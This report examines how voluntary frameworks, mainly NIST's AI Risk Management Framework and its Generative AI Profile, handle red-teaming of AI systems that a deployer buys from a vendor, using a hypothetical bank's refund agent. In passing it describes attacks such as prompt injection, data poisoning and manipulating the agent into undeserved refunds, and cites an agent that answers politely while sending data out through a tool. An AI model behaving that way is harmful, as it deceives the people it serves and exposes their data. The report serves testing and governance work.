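# Red-teaming AI vendors under voluntary risk frameworks

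## What is AI red-teaming, and who are the vendor, the deployer and the third party?

AI red-teaming is structured testing in which people or programs try to make an AI system fail or cause harm, so that its flaws can be found and fixed. Companies that train large AI models often do it before a release. Most organisations that use AI buy it from a vendor, whose product often runs on a model that another company trained. In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) encourages organisations to test AI systems and separately advises them to manage the risks of the systems they buy. Many buyers rely on tests run by their vendor or by the developer of the underlying model. How far they can rely on these tests depends on what the testers examined and whom they worked for, and the field's vocabulary makes both hard to tell.

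### Red-teaming and other kinds of checking

NIST's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* defines the term as a "structured testing effort" that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, often with help from its developers and under controlled conditions. The wording comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but NIST has kept the definition. The order's longer version, summarised in Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024), also mentioned adversarial methods and listed harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks from misuse among the flaws to look for. Red-teaming therefore covers a chatbot that insults a customer as well as one that leaks her account number.

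In a manual exercise, testers play an attacker or a frustrated ordinary user, and record what they tried and what the system did. Programs can do much of this work. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which an attacking model supplies the inputs, the target responds, and a judge model evaluates the response. With agents, meaning AI systems that take actions through software tools as well as producing text, testers also have to watch the actions, because someone reading only the text could pass an unsafe agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that answers politely while it sends data out through one of its tools.

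The label "red-teaming" covers very different amounts of work. At a Carnegie Mellon University workshop in February 2024, Hoda Heidari, a professor there, summarised six exercises that technology companies had reported publicly. Some teams were made up of subject experts, some of randomly sampled community members, and some of language models. The number of rounds ranged from one to several, and in some cases the companies judged their findings too sensitive to publish. A vendor's statement that it has "red-teamed" a product therefore doesn't specify who did the testing, how many rounds they ran or whether the findings were published.

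*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red-teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. The RAND Corporation used the same colours for the American and Soviet sides in its Cold War simulations. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began sending independent evaluators to look for weaknesses in classified computer systems as an intruder would, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for similar work. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term. Less than a year later DEF CON, a large hacker conference, hosted what was then the biggest AI red-teaming exercise.

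Red-teaming is one of several ways to check an AI system, which NIST groups under the name test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Engineers verify software by checking it against its specification, and validate it by checking that it suits its purpose. In *AI Red Teaming*, a post for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, Spring and Bawa describe red-teaming as part of TEVV for AI, and TEVV for AI as part of the software testing that engineers have practised for more than four decades. They cite the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in the 1980s, to show that ordinary programs had safety failures long before AI did.

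A benchmark gives every system the same tasks and a score, while red-teamers adapt their approach to what the system does. This helps them find failures nobody had thought to test for, but it also makes the results of two teams hard to compare. When a program works through a stock list of attacks, the exercise starts to resemble a benchmark, and for that reason *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes the line between red-teaming and benchmarking as blurred.

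Audits are a looser category. In *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy organisation, Bogen (2025) observes that people often use "audit", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. "Audit" typically implies some independent analysis, but an auditor may check only that a company has a risk-management process in place, without attacking the product. Bogen also distinguishes two aims of red-teaming. Finding harms nobody foresaw requires a broad mix of testers who can explore realistic scenarios freely, while measuring whether a particular safeguard holds is better done by specialists, perhaps following a set protocol. An organisation that has not decided which aim it has may end up with the wrong kind of exercise.

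Monitoring begins once the system is in use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, recommends a system for developers and users to report adverse events after release, much as aviation staff already report safety incidents in confidence. Monitoring is needed even if the system was tested before deployment. Majumdar and colleagues treat it as common knowledge that no amount of such testing can anticipate every problem.

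### From the developer to the customer

An AI product usually involves several parties. The model developer trains the underlying model. The vendor builds a product on that model and sells it. The deployer puts the product to use with its own staff, customers or data, and the users are the people who interact with it. One company can hold more than one of these roles, as when a developer sells a finished assistant directly to businesses. The terms for these roles vary. The NIST guide *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) uses "AI model producers", "AI system producers" and "AI system acquirers", while the European Union's AI Act uses "providers" and "deployers".

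In a hypothetical case, a regional bank buys a customer-service agent from a vendor. The vendor built the agent on a large developer's model, which the vendor accesses over the internet. The agent can read account records and issue refunds, such as for fees the bank charged in error. A failure could cost the bank money or expose a customer's financial information.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
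|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training data and inner workings; its own test results; the vendor's requests to the model, as far as the contract allows | The model, including which version it offers; any filters it runs around the model |
| Vendor | The agent's instructions, tools, filters and logs; the model's answers, but not its inner workings | Everything in the agent except the model itself; the choice of model |
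| Bank | Its own account records, refund policy and complaints; the agent's conversations and refunds | Which records the agent may open; how large a refund it may issue alone; when a member of staff must approve; whether to keep the agent running |
| Customer | Their own account and conversation | What they type |

No party sees the whole arrangement. The bank cannot read the instructions the vendor wrote for the agent. The developer has never seen the bank's refund policy, and the vendor knows only what the bank has explained of it.

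### The model and the system around it

The developer supplies a model and the vendor sells a system, and testing one does not test the other. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers, kept 37, and manually reviewed more than 80 policy, standards and technical documents. They found that official definitions are often ambiguous or inconsistent, especially about where a model ends and a system begins. For today's neural networks, they propose that a model consists of trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the architecture needed to run them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects these and anything else in the product. Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model likewise needs further components, such as a user interface,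 to become a system.

By this test the bank's agent is a system. Its system prompt (the vendor's standing instructions), the refund tool and any bank documents the agent looks up while answering are all outside the model. Fine-tuning, which means further training on new examples, changes the model itself. Filters that screen inputs and outputs are harder to classify because some contain trained parameters of their own, but Sun and colleagues count filters added for safety as parts of the system.

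Companies do not consistently separate the model from the product built around it in their own documents. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and switched to "system cards" from GPT-4 onward, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also describes product-level safety filtering. A buyer who reads that "the model" passed a test would have to ask what other components were in place during the test. The difference can also matter in court. Sun and colleagues discuss a Chinese case in which the court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the underlying model because it found that components they had added had drawn out the behaviour.

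Much red-teaming has nevertheless covered only the model. The six exercises in Heidari's summary mainly tested language models, and she wanted any team to decide early whether to test the model in isolation or the broader system. Majumdar and colleagues go further and argue that AI red-teaming has narrowed to finding flaws in models and has lost the older habit of questioning a whole plan. They want teams to examine the system from conception to retirement, including how people use it. For the bank, that would mean asking whether an agent should issue refunds at all.

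### Two meanings of "third party"

The term "third party" means a supplier in purchasing and an outside examiner in writing on audits. A bank's third-party risk team, for example, deals with vendors. NIST's framework also uses the term for suppliers when it covers software and data from outside, as do Majumdar and colleagues when they tell red teams to question the choice of "third-party components". Spring and Bawa use it for examiners when they define AI red-teaming as "the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems". Taken literally, their definition would exclude a developer's own red team, which NIST's definition does not.

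The two senses of "third party" can make a checklist item ambiguous. Suppose the bank's policy calls for "third-party AI testing" and the vendor has tested its own agent. The bank has complied if the policy means that somebody must test what suppliers provide, but not if it means that an independent examiner must do the testing. The policy would avoid this problem if it used "vendor" for the supplier and "outside tester" for a person or firm that tests a system it neither built nor uses.

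In the phrase "third-party testing", "third party" still means the examiner. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish first-party evaluations by the model's developer, second-party evaluations by contractors working for the developer, and third-party evaluations. They attribute the value of third-party evaluations partly to the evaluators' lack of commercial and contractual ties to the developer.

The bank's agent has two builders, the model's developer and the vendor, and each one's tests of its own product are first-party. A security firm that the vendor pays to attack the agent is a second party. A university researcher who examines it unasked, with no agreement with either company, is a third party. The labels fit the bank badly because Bommasani and colleagues were writing about model developers, and a customer that tests what it has bought is neither the builder nor free of a contract with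 the builder. If the bank hires a testing firm, that firm is a third party under the literal definition, although the vendor's customer is paying it. Bogen handles such cases more easily by treating independence as a matter of degree, which depends on who chooses the systems to examine, decides what questions testers may ask and controls the release of the findings.

### Why anyone follows a voluntary framework

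A voluntary framework is published guidance, or a set of commitments, that no law requires an organisation to follow. A typical example is the NIST guide by Booth and colleagues, which organisations outside government may choose to use. Booth and colleagues offer it as a starting point to adapt and state that it is not a checklist.

Companies have reasons to adopt such guidance anyway. Panellists at the Carnegie Mellon University workshop named market forces, existing regulation in particular industries, and stricter rules abroad, which global firms may find simpler to meet everywhere. *AI Red Teaming Advancing Safe Secure AI Systems* (2024), a policy paper from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, argues that federal agencies also shape private standards through what they buy. Bommasani and colleagues add that firms which disclose their practices and let others verify them may reduce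 their exposure to liability, and Bogen expects commercial developers to see much of this work as managing business risk. These are informed opinions about motive, and none is based on data about how many firms adopted a framework and why.

For a regional bank, the most immediate benefit may be a shared vocabulary. Booth and colleagues suggest that buyers use the terms of their guide to tell vendors and developers what security they need. They also suggest that a buyer sign an agreement recording who is responsible for each practice and how each party will attest that it has done its part. If the bank and its vendor sign an agreement that includes red-teaming, the contract requires the vendor to do that testing, even though no statute does.

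## What does the NIST framework say about testing a system bought from a vendor?

A bank that wanted to include red-teaming in a vendor contract would probably look for wording in NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework gives detailed advice on red-teaming and on managing suppliers, but it doesn't settle who should red-team a product that one company builds and another uses. NIST traces the framework to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, in which Congress directed the agency to offer organisations a voluntary resource. According to the framework's website, the work took 18 months and involved more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government. NIST released version 1.0 in January 2023.

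### The four functions and the Generative AI Profile

The framework divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities and culture. Map covers what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Measure covers testing and other kinds of assessment, and Manage covers the decisions that follow, such as fixing a flaw, accepting a risk or withdrawing the system. For the regional bank with the customer-service agent, mapping would include recording that the agent can issue refunds. Measuring would show how often a tester can talk the agent into a refund that the bank doesn't owe, and managing might mean lowering the refund limit. Governing would include deciding who at the bank is responsible for this work.

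Each function breaks down into categories and numbered subcategories, which describe outcomes without explaining how to reach them. The outcome for Measure 2.7, for example, is that an organisation has evaluated and documented its system's security and resilience. In July 2024 NIST added more concrete suggestions for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called by its subtitle, the Generative AI Profile, or its number, NIST AI 600-1. A profile adapts the framework to one technology, sector or use.

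The profile attaches just over 200 suggested actions to 49 subcategories. Each action's code shows where it belongs. For example, MS-2.7-007 is the seventh action under Measure 2.7, and the prefixes GV, MP and MG stand for Govern, Map and Manage. NIST tags every action with the risks it addresses, from a list of twelve. One is "value chain and component integration", which covers problems that come in with a supplier's data, models or software. Below each table, NIST lists the relevant kinds of work, such as AI development, AI deployment or procurement, but the profile doesn't say more specifically who should act.

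### The red-teaming actions

Eleven actions mention red-teaming or red-teamers. In the broadest, GV-4.1-002, NIST suggests that organisations establish policies for measuring risk in the context of use, with standardised protocols and "AI red-teaming or independent external evaluations". An organisation can follow this action without red-teaming. MP-5.1-005 offers a similar choice between adversarial role-play, red-teaming and chaos testing (deliberately disrupting parts of a system to see how the rest copes) to find unforeseen failures. MP-2.3-005 calls for plans for regular adversarial testing but doesn't use the word "red-teaming".

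Under action MS-1.1-008, an organisation decides for which uses, capabilities and harms red-teaming would be most useful. Under action MG-1.3-002, it uses red-teaming, among other methods, to check whether the safeguards it has chosen work.

The red-teaming actions under Measure 2 are the most specific about what to attack. Under MS-2.7-007, which covers security, testers check whether someone could misuse the system against others, for instance to write malicious code, and whether the system itself withstands attack. NIST's examples include prompt injection (slipping instructions into the text a system reads) and data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from). Under MS-2.10-001, which covers privacy, testers look for leaks of training data, personal or confidential information, and users' locations. For fairness, MS-2.11-002 suggests prompts that change one detail about a person,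 such as their sex, and prompts with almost no context, such as the single word "leader". The bank could try some of this on its agent, but it could not examine the developer's training data for signs of tampering.

Other Measure actions concern the quality of an exercise. MS-1.3-002 recommends consulting people who know the setting or who represent those it affects. MS-1.3-003 says the organisation should verify that the people running the exercise had no direct part in developing the same model. MS-2.8-002 says it should also document its instructions to red-teamers, which would let a later reader judge what the red-teamers were looking for. MS-2.5-001 warns against extrapolating from "narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments", and MS-4.2-002 recommends evaluating a system in real-world scenarios because these can reveal problems that a controlled test misses.

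NIST describes four kinds of red team in Appendix A. A team from the general public draws on its members' own experience and works best when it is large. An expert team knows a field such as medicine or cybersecurity. A team that combines the two is useful when specialists are hard to recruit, since a few experts can check or rewrite the public members' prompts. In a human-AI team, a generative model does part of the attacking, which can cost less than using people alone and may bring out different harms.

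The choice among them depends on the use case, and NIST doesn't discuss which kind suits a bought product. It says the quality of the results depends on the team's background and expertise, and that the team should know both the field and the social setting where the system will operate. The bank can help with this because its fraud staff know how people try to obtain refunds they aren't owed. NIST also says organisations should analyse the results further before basing decisions on them.

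### The vendor actions

The advice on suppliers is mostly about contracts, checks before purchase, monitoring and incidents.

| Action | What NIST suggests | What it could mean for the bank's agent |
|---|---|---|
| GV-6.1-004 | Write contracts and service agreements that specify quality standards, security requirements and the ownership and origin of content | Require that the agent never reveal one customer's records to another |
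| GV-6.1-006 | Include contract clauses that allow the organisation to evaluate a supplier's processes and standards | Obtain the right to examine how the vendor develops and checks the agent |
| GV-6.1-009 | Extend checks on vendors to privacy, security and intellectual property; look vendors and tools up in incident and vulnerability databases | Search for known incidents involving the vendor or the underlying model |
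| GV-6.2-003 | Plan and rehearse the response to incidents in supplied technology, and define who owns each part of it | Decide who switches off refunds if the agent fails at night |
| GV-6.2-004 | Set policies for continuous monitoring of suppliers' systems in use | Watch for unusual patterns of refunds |
| GV-6.2-007 | Review contracts for clear liability, for changes in the system over time and for notice of serious incidents | Require the vendor to report a serious failure at another customer |
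| MP-4.1-007 | Re-evaluate models that someone has fine-tuned or enhanced on top of a supplier's model | Ask for a new evaluation after the vendor fine-tunes the model on banking conversations |
| MG-3.1-001 | Apply the organisation's own risk tolerances and controls to supplied resources; reassess risk after fine-tuning | Hold the agent to the limits that apply to the bank's other systems |
| MG-3.1-003 | Re-assess a model after fine-tuning or after connecting it to documents, and whenever its use was not part of the initial testing | Re-assess before the agent starts to answer questions about mortgages |
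| MG-3.1-005 | Review suppliers' system cards and model cards | Read the developer's published account of its model |

The right described in GV-6.1-006 covers the supplier's "processes and standards", so a bank could exercise it just by reading the vendor's testing policy and interviewing its engineers. The bank would have to ask separately in the contract for permission to attack the agent itself or hire someone to do it.

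The advice on attestation reports has a similar limit. In appendix section A.1.3, on third parties, NIST suggests that organisations apply the tools they already use for other purchases. These include software bills of materials, which list a product's components, and reports under the Statement on Standards for Attestation Engagements, a US auditing standard. In such a report, an outside examiner gives a signed opinion on an organisation's controls for its customers to rely on. One control might be a rule that the vendor tests every new version of its agent. The bank could learn from the report that the vendor follows this rule, but not necessarily whether the agent resists manipulation. NIST gives no guidance on what these reports should cover for an AI system.

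### Where red-teaming and purchasing meet

The wording of the actions supports the view that NIST largely kept red-teaming separate from purchasing. None of the 22 actions in the three tables that deal most directly with suppliers (Govern 6.1, Govern 6.2 and Manage 3.1) mentions red-teaming. The eleven red-teaming actions don't mention vendors, suppliers or third parties, and neither do the sixteen Measure tables, where a deployer would look for instructions on testing. NIST lists procurement as relevant work under Govern 6.1 and Map 4.1, but not under any Measure table.

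The separation is less complete in the risk tags and in a few neighbouring actions. Of the eleven actions, only GV-4.1-002, on policies for red-teaming or external evaluation, carries the value chain tag. In MG-3.1-002, NIST suggests that organisations test for value chain risks such as data poisoning, which is also among the attacks to red-team in MS-2.7-007. NIST lists AI deployment among the relevant kinds of work under Measure 2.7, 2.10 and 2.11, so the tables on security, privacy and fairness are not meant only for developers. In A.1.3, it also says that many of the actions it suggests elsewhere are options for dealing with third parties.

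A bank that wanted to test the system could use these suggested actions to justify it. The developer probably hasn't evaluated its model for issuing refunds at this bank, so MG-3.1-003 applies. MS-2.7-007 lists attacks to test, MS-1.3-003 keeps the agent's builders from evaluating their own work, and GV-6.1-006 gives the bank a reason to raise testing with the vendor. But NIST has not combined these actions into a single case for testing, and another bank could do much less. "Re-assess" in MG-3.1-003 need not mean red-teaming. A bank that read the developer's latest model card, as MG-3.1-005 suggests, might argue in good faith that it had re-assessed the risk.

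The profile does not name the party that should red-team a bought product, so the developer, the vendor and the bank can each assume the red-teaming actions are meant for someone else. It gives more guidance on how to do the testing, including the attacks to try, the kinds of team and the need for testers who did not build the model. But a bank writing a test plan from it would still have to decide how many testers to use, how long they should work and whether they may access the live system.

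NIST leaves each organisation to decide what standard a product should meet. Under GV-4.1-002, organisations establish policies with "standardized measurement protocols", and under GV-1.3-002 they set minimum thresholds for approving deployment, but NIST supplies neither the protocols nor the thresholds. A vendor could therefore report that it had followed the profile whether its testers broke the agent in one attempt out of a hundred or in half of them.

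The buyer may not see such figures, since no action calls for vendors to share red-team findings with customers. MS-2.3-003 covers sharing pre-deployment test results with "relevant GAI Actors", and its example is people with the authority to approve a release. GV-2.1-001 is closer, because it covers communicating incidents and performance to "downstream stakeholders". To rely on it, the buyer would have to argue that red-team findings count as performance.

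### NIST's case for leaving it open

At the start of its action tables, NIST explains the gaps. How an organisation carries out an action will vary with the type of risk, the system, its stage of life and the parties involved. An action that matters to a developer may not matter to a deployer, and organisations should decide which actions apply to their own circumstances and uses. The framework as a whole takes the same approach. NIST describes it as "non-sector specific, and use-case agnostic" and intends organisations of all sizes to be able to adapt it.

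This is a sound reason not to prescribe the content of a test. A hospital and a bank need different testers, attacks and pass marks, and a shop whose chatbot only gives its opening hours may need very little testing.

It is a weaker reason for not addressing who does the testing. NIST addressed the same question for incidents in general terms. GV-6.2-003 includes defining who owns each function in the response to an incident, and GV-6.2-007 includes a clear assignment of liability and responsibility for incidents. Both actions fit a hospital, a bank or a shop. An action on testing could have been just as general, suggesting, for example, that buyer and vendor record in their contract which of them red-teams which component and who sees the results. Such a clause could arguably fit under the "security requirements" of GV-6.1-004, and a document with over 200 actions may hardly need another,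 but a buyer has to know that testing is missing before it can think of adding it there.

The appendix contains a better argument for not setting a standard. NIST writes there that existing pre-deployment tests may be inadequate, unsystematic or mismatched to the setting where people will use the system. Elsewhere in the profile, it calls the science of AI measurement and safety generally immature. A pass mark written in 2024 would have given buyers a threshold with little evidence to support it.

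NIST drafted the profile with a public working group that concentrated on governance, content provenance (records of where a text or image came from and who changed it), testing before deployment and incident disclosure. NIST acknowledges that the profile's actions mainly address these four subjects, which do not include purchasing. This focus may explain why four of the ten actions under Govern 6.1 deal with content provenance, while none deals with testing what a supplier delivers.

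### What commenters asked for

Demand for firmer standards predates the profile. Executive Order 14110 called for "rigorous standards for extensive red-team testing" before a system's public release, as quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's March 2024 paper for NIST. In a February 2024 response to a NIST request for information, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, asked for evaluation guidelines that focus on outcomes rather than specific technical methods (IAPS, 2024). NIST took a similar approach.

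IAPS wanted more on outside testers than NIST went on to provide. It argued that evaluation, red-teaming and audits by independent third parties give people outside the industry more reliable information than developers' in-house work. It recommended that organisations bring in outside expertise and pay more for it where necessary. It also wanted NIST to ask evaluators what they need and then set minimum resourcing standards for auditors. This was one submission, and its argument for outside scrutiny was about developers, so a bank could not have used it alone to decide what to require of a vendor.

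NIST released the public draft of the profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), for comment in April and replaced it with the final version on 26 July 2024. The final version includes part of what IAPS had asked for. GV-3.2-001 calls for policies that support oversight with independent evaluations, whose type and robustness should be proportional to the risks. It sets no resourcing standard for auditors and leaves each organisation to decide what counts as proportional.

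### The public exercises of 2024

A few months later, outside testers tried the profile out. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes two exercises in the United States that the non-profit Humane Intelligence helped to run. The first took place online in September and October 2024 as part of a NIST pilot programme called Assessing the Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Any US resident aged 18 or over could enrol, and 457 did. The exercise was a capture-the-flag contest, a format common in computer security in which participants score points by completing set challenges.

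The participants attacked three language models in three scenarios. They tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, factual errors or nonsensical itineraries from a travel adviser, and spoilers from a guide to films and television. The stakes were low compared with those of a bank's agent, but the scenarios let the participants attack each model in a particular use.

The second exercise also tested the profile itself. It ran from 24 to 26 October at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security, and an unnamed US government partner helped to organise it. The organisers selected the red-teamers from the 30 highest scorers in the online contest and divided them into two teams. They used set criteria to choose four companies or other owners that had applied to submit their models or applications. The systems tested were office productivity tools that could, for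 example, turn text into video or answer questions about documents. The teams tried to provoke failures in six risk categories, apparently chosen from the profile's twelve. They also had to judge how useful those categories were as a framework for red-teaming.

A deployer that wants to base a test on the profile would benefit from knowing what they concluded, but Kennedy and colleagues don't report this or the number of successful attacks. Their paper is a short outline of a conference presentation. They present the exercises as an attempt to address an existing criticism that popular lists of AI risks are too general to use in most engagements because each setting has its own norms. They conclude that such exercises produce meaningful results and could work in many countries, but they helped to organise the exercises themselves. One co-author, Reva Schwartz, is also among those NIST thanks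 for contributions to the profile.

The exercises show that outsiders can red-team a finished product along the lines of the profile when its owner volunteers it. No one took part as a customer, so the exercises don't show what happens when a customer asks to test a product and the vendor would rather not allow it. Kennedy and colleagues call this problem a "responsibility gap". They argue that many people believe AI laboratories alone are responsible for safety, and that companies building applications may be unable or unwilling to test them well and may trust that the underlying model is safe enough. They suggest public exercises partly as a service to small and medium-sized companies that could not afford such testing themselves.

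### The revision and the draft on evaluation

NIST is now revising the framework, though not because of this gap. According to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 tasked NIST with removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these subjects concerns suppliers, but if NIST carried the changes over to the profile, they could affect some of the actions a deployer might use. The contractual right to evaluate a supplier, GV-6.1-006, is tagged with only one risk, "information integrity", which NIST defines partly through misinformation campaigns. MS-2.11-002, which includes red-teaming for bias, involves measuring performance across demographic groups.

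As of 6 December 2026, the version to cite is still 1.0. In August 2026 NIST had a notice on the framework's website that "a revised version is in progress", and its site lists no successor. Some other websites have already reported one. AI Security Wire's *NIST Publishes AI RMF 2.0 with New Guidance on Adversarial Machine Learning* announces a second version with substantial new content on the security of the model supply chain. A deployer that believed this might assume that NIST had already dealt with bought systems.

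NIST has also changed the consortium through which it works with outside organisations. The consortium began in 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with about 200 industry partners. The National (2026) reported that NIST had renamed it and redirected it towards AI innovation and adoption, to help carry out the Action Plan. Its six task groups focus on measurement science and evaluation, so testing remains its main work.

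The most relevant new document is NIST AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which covers how to design an evaluation. NIST published the initial public draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 6 October. The draft sets out a four-stage method for turning an organisation's own TEVV objectives into a customised assessment, called a "TEVV-Athlon". The organisation puts the system through "events" and "tools", which produce data on "blocks" related to whatever it wants to measure. The draft also includes a worked example and practical guidance for running an assessment.

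For the bank, an event might be a session in which fraud staff try to talk the agent into undeserved refunds, and the concept of interest might be resistance to manipulation. The method would help the bank decide how to test, which the profile only partly explains. NIST also invited comments from procurement specialists and others who use evaluation reports, so it recognises that many readers of test results did not run the tests.

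The draft is flexible by design, however. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that coordinates US standards, contrasts the approach with one-size-fits-all tests (*NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). If three vendors each design an assessment around their own objectives, the bank will receive three results that it cannot easily compare. In the AI Technology Evaluation, a service announced in July 2026, NIST will instead grade models in select areas on exclusive data (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). Common data should make the grades comparable, but they will cover only models, and the bank is buying a system.

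### The "SI" label

Readers of NIST's latest publications will also see AI called "superintelligence". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that President Trump ordered federal departments and agencies in September 2026 to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence". The word usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and some agencies still write "AI". NIST has retitled its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), which keeps its original publication date. The version modified on 30 September 2026 still uses the name "AI Risk Management Framework".

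Calling a system "SI" instead of "AI" doesn't change what the framework covers. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) defines an "SI agent" as a system that can receive information and act on its own towards a given goal. The bank's agent would fit that description without being superhuman. A contract that cites NIST documents by number, such as NIST AI 600-1, avoids any argument over whether a document about "SI" applies to a product sold as "AI".

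The new publications add some material on attacks and incidents, but little on buying systems. The ten practices in the October document are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, although NIST, NSA and CISA note that they may also apply to deployers. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning systems, with a focus on agents, and is taking comments until 18 December. Its intended readers include people who deploy and evaluate systems. The bank and its vendor could use the taxonomy's terms to state which attacks a test has covered.

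NIST has also acknowledged that the division of labour needs more work, at least after an incident. In May 2026 it held a workshop on incident management with more than 400 participants. NIST's bulletin of 2 November on the resulting report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists clarifying "coordination and responsibilities across model developers, deployers, and users" among future tasks. The bulletin has no item on who should test a system before a customer buys it.

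## What do other voluntary frameworks ask, and do companies do it?

The bank could also cite voluntary frameworks other than NIST's when it negotiates with its vendor. The vendor may hold a certificate under an international standard, and the developer of the underlying model may have made promises to one or more governments. The bank would want to know whether such a framework includes adversarial testing, covers systems that an organisation buys, and calls for testers from outside the company. Frameworks for ordinary businesses usually cover bought systems, but some contain little about adversarial testing. The largest developers' commitments often include red-teaming, but only of their own models.

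### Frameworks for organisations that use AI

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a standard for management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. An organisation can pay an accredited body to audit and certify it against the standard, which is not possible with NIST's framework. One control in the standard's annex covers how the organisation verifies and validates AI systems. Others cover whether suppliers' products fit the organisation's approach to responsible AI, and how it divides responsibilities with suppliers and customers. None of the controls requires red-teaming by name, and an organisation may leave a control out if it records why.

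The auditor checks the vendor's procedures but doesn't attack the agent, so a certificate has the same limit as the attestation reports that NIST recommends. A vendor can also get only part of its business certified, so the bank would need to check that the certificate covers the team that makes the agent.

Singapore's guidance is closer to what the bank needs because it concerns finished applications. In May 2025 the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit it set up, released a draft "starter kit" for testing applications built on language models. The draft covers made-up answers, undesirable content, leaks of confidential data, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts (inputs written to make an application break its rules).

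The two bodies had already begun to try external testing. In the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which started in February 2025, they paired 17 organisations deploying generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The organisers' report, also from May, is mainly about method. Deployers and testers had to spend time working out which risks mattered for each application. Nobody had suitable test data to hand, so people and AI models had to write realistic and adversarial cases. Checking only the final answers was not always enough, and it helped to check intermediate steps too, such as which documents an application had retrieved before it answered. Testers needed language models as judges because people could not read every answer, but they had to design those judges carefully and check them against human opinion.

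The pilot is the closest of the voluntary schemes to a test of the bank's agent, because an outside firm examined a particular application in its own setting. It doesn't show how often such applications fail, because the deployers volunteered, the pairs tested different things in different ways, and the organisers did not publish a common score. A bank could not follow the advice to look at the agent's intermediate steps if its vendor hides them.

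Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have adapted NIST's framework to general-purpose AI models, which other companies can put to many uses. They published version 1.1 of their profile in January 2025. They are more direct than NIST about adversarial testing, and rank using red teams to find dangerous capabilities and vulnerabilities among their high-priority steps. They also divide the work between upstream developers, who train a model, and downstream developers and deployers, who build on it or use it. They recommend that each party take on the tasks it has the information and ability to do, especially where it has much more of both than the others.

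Under this principle, the developer would test whether its model helps people write malicious software, because only the developer can retrain the model. The vendor would test the refund tool. The principle is less helpful when one party has the relevant knowledge and another has control. For example, the bank knows best how fraudsters ask for refunds, but the vendor controls the agent's instructions, so each could reasonably expect the other to organise the test.

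A US bank might turn first to the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework. The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit supported by financial firms, published it in February 2026 with the backing of the US Treasury. The framework turns NIST's four functions into 230 control objectives for financial firms. A firm first answers a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI, and the answers determine which objectives apply. This gives a regional bank a more manageable list than NIST's profile, which has no such guide. Because the objectives follow NIST's structure, they extend to suppliers. The bank would still have to read the objectives for its stage of adoption closely to see whether meeting them involves attacking the agent or only reviewing the vendor's evidence.

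### Commitments by the developers of the largest models

The company that trained the model behind the bank's agent has probably made separate promises about testing. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) traces the first major set to July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. President Trump's later repeal of the Biden order on AI did not undo the commitments.

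The first commitment is to red-team models or systems both internally and externally, for risks that include chemical, biological and nuclear threats, hacking, systems that act autonomously, and harm to society. The fourth is to encourage outsiders to look for vulnerabilities by offering bounties for reports. The July 2023 version of the commitments covered only generative models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September version covered models more powerful than the best one the signatory had already produced. A vendor that builds an agent on somebody else's released model would therefore have little to red-team under these terms, even if it had signed.

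Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, listing internal and external red-teaming among the practices they would follow. They also promised to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to each company. In a new step, they promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they assess severe risks and when they would consider those risks intolerable. These frameworks cover the most serious dangers of the developer's own models and do not address products that a bank might buy from a vendor.

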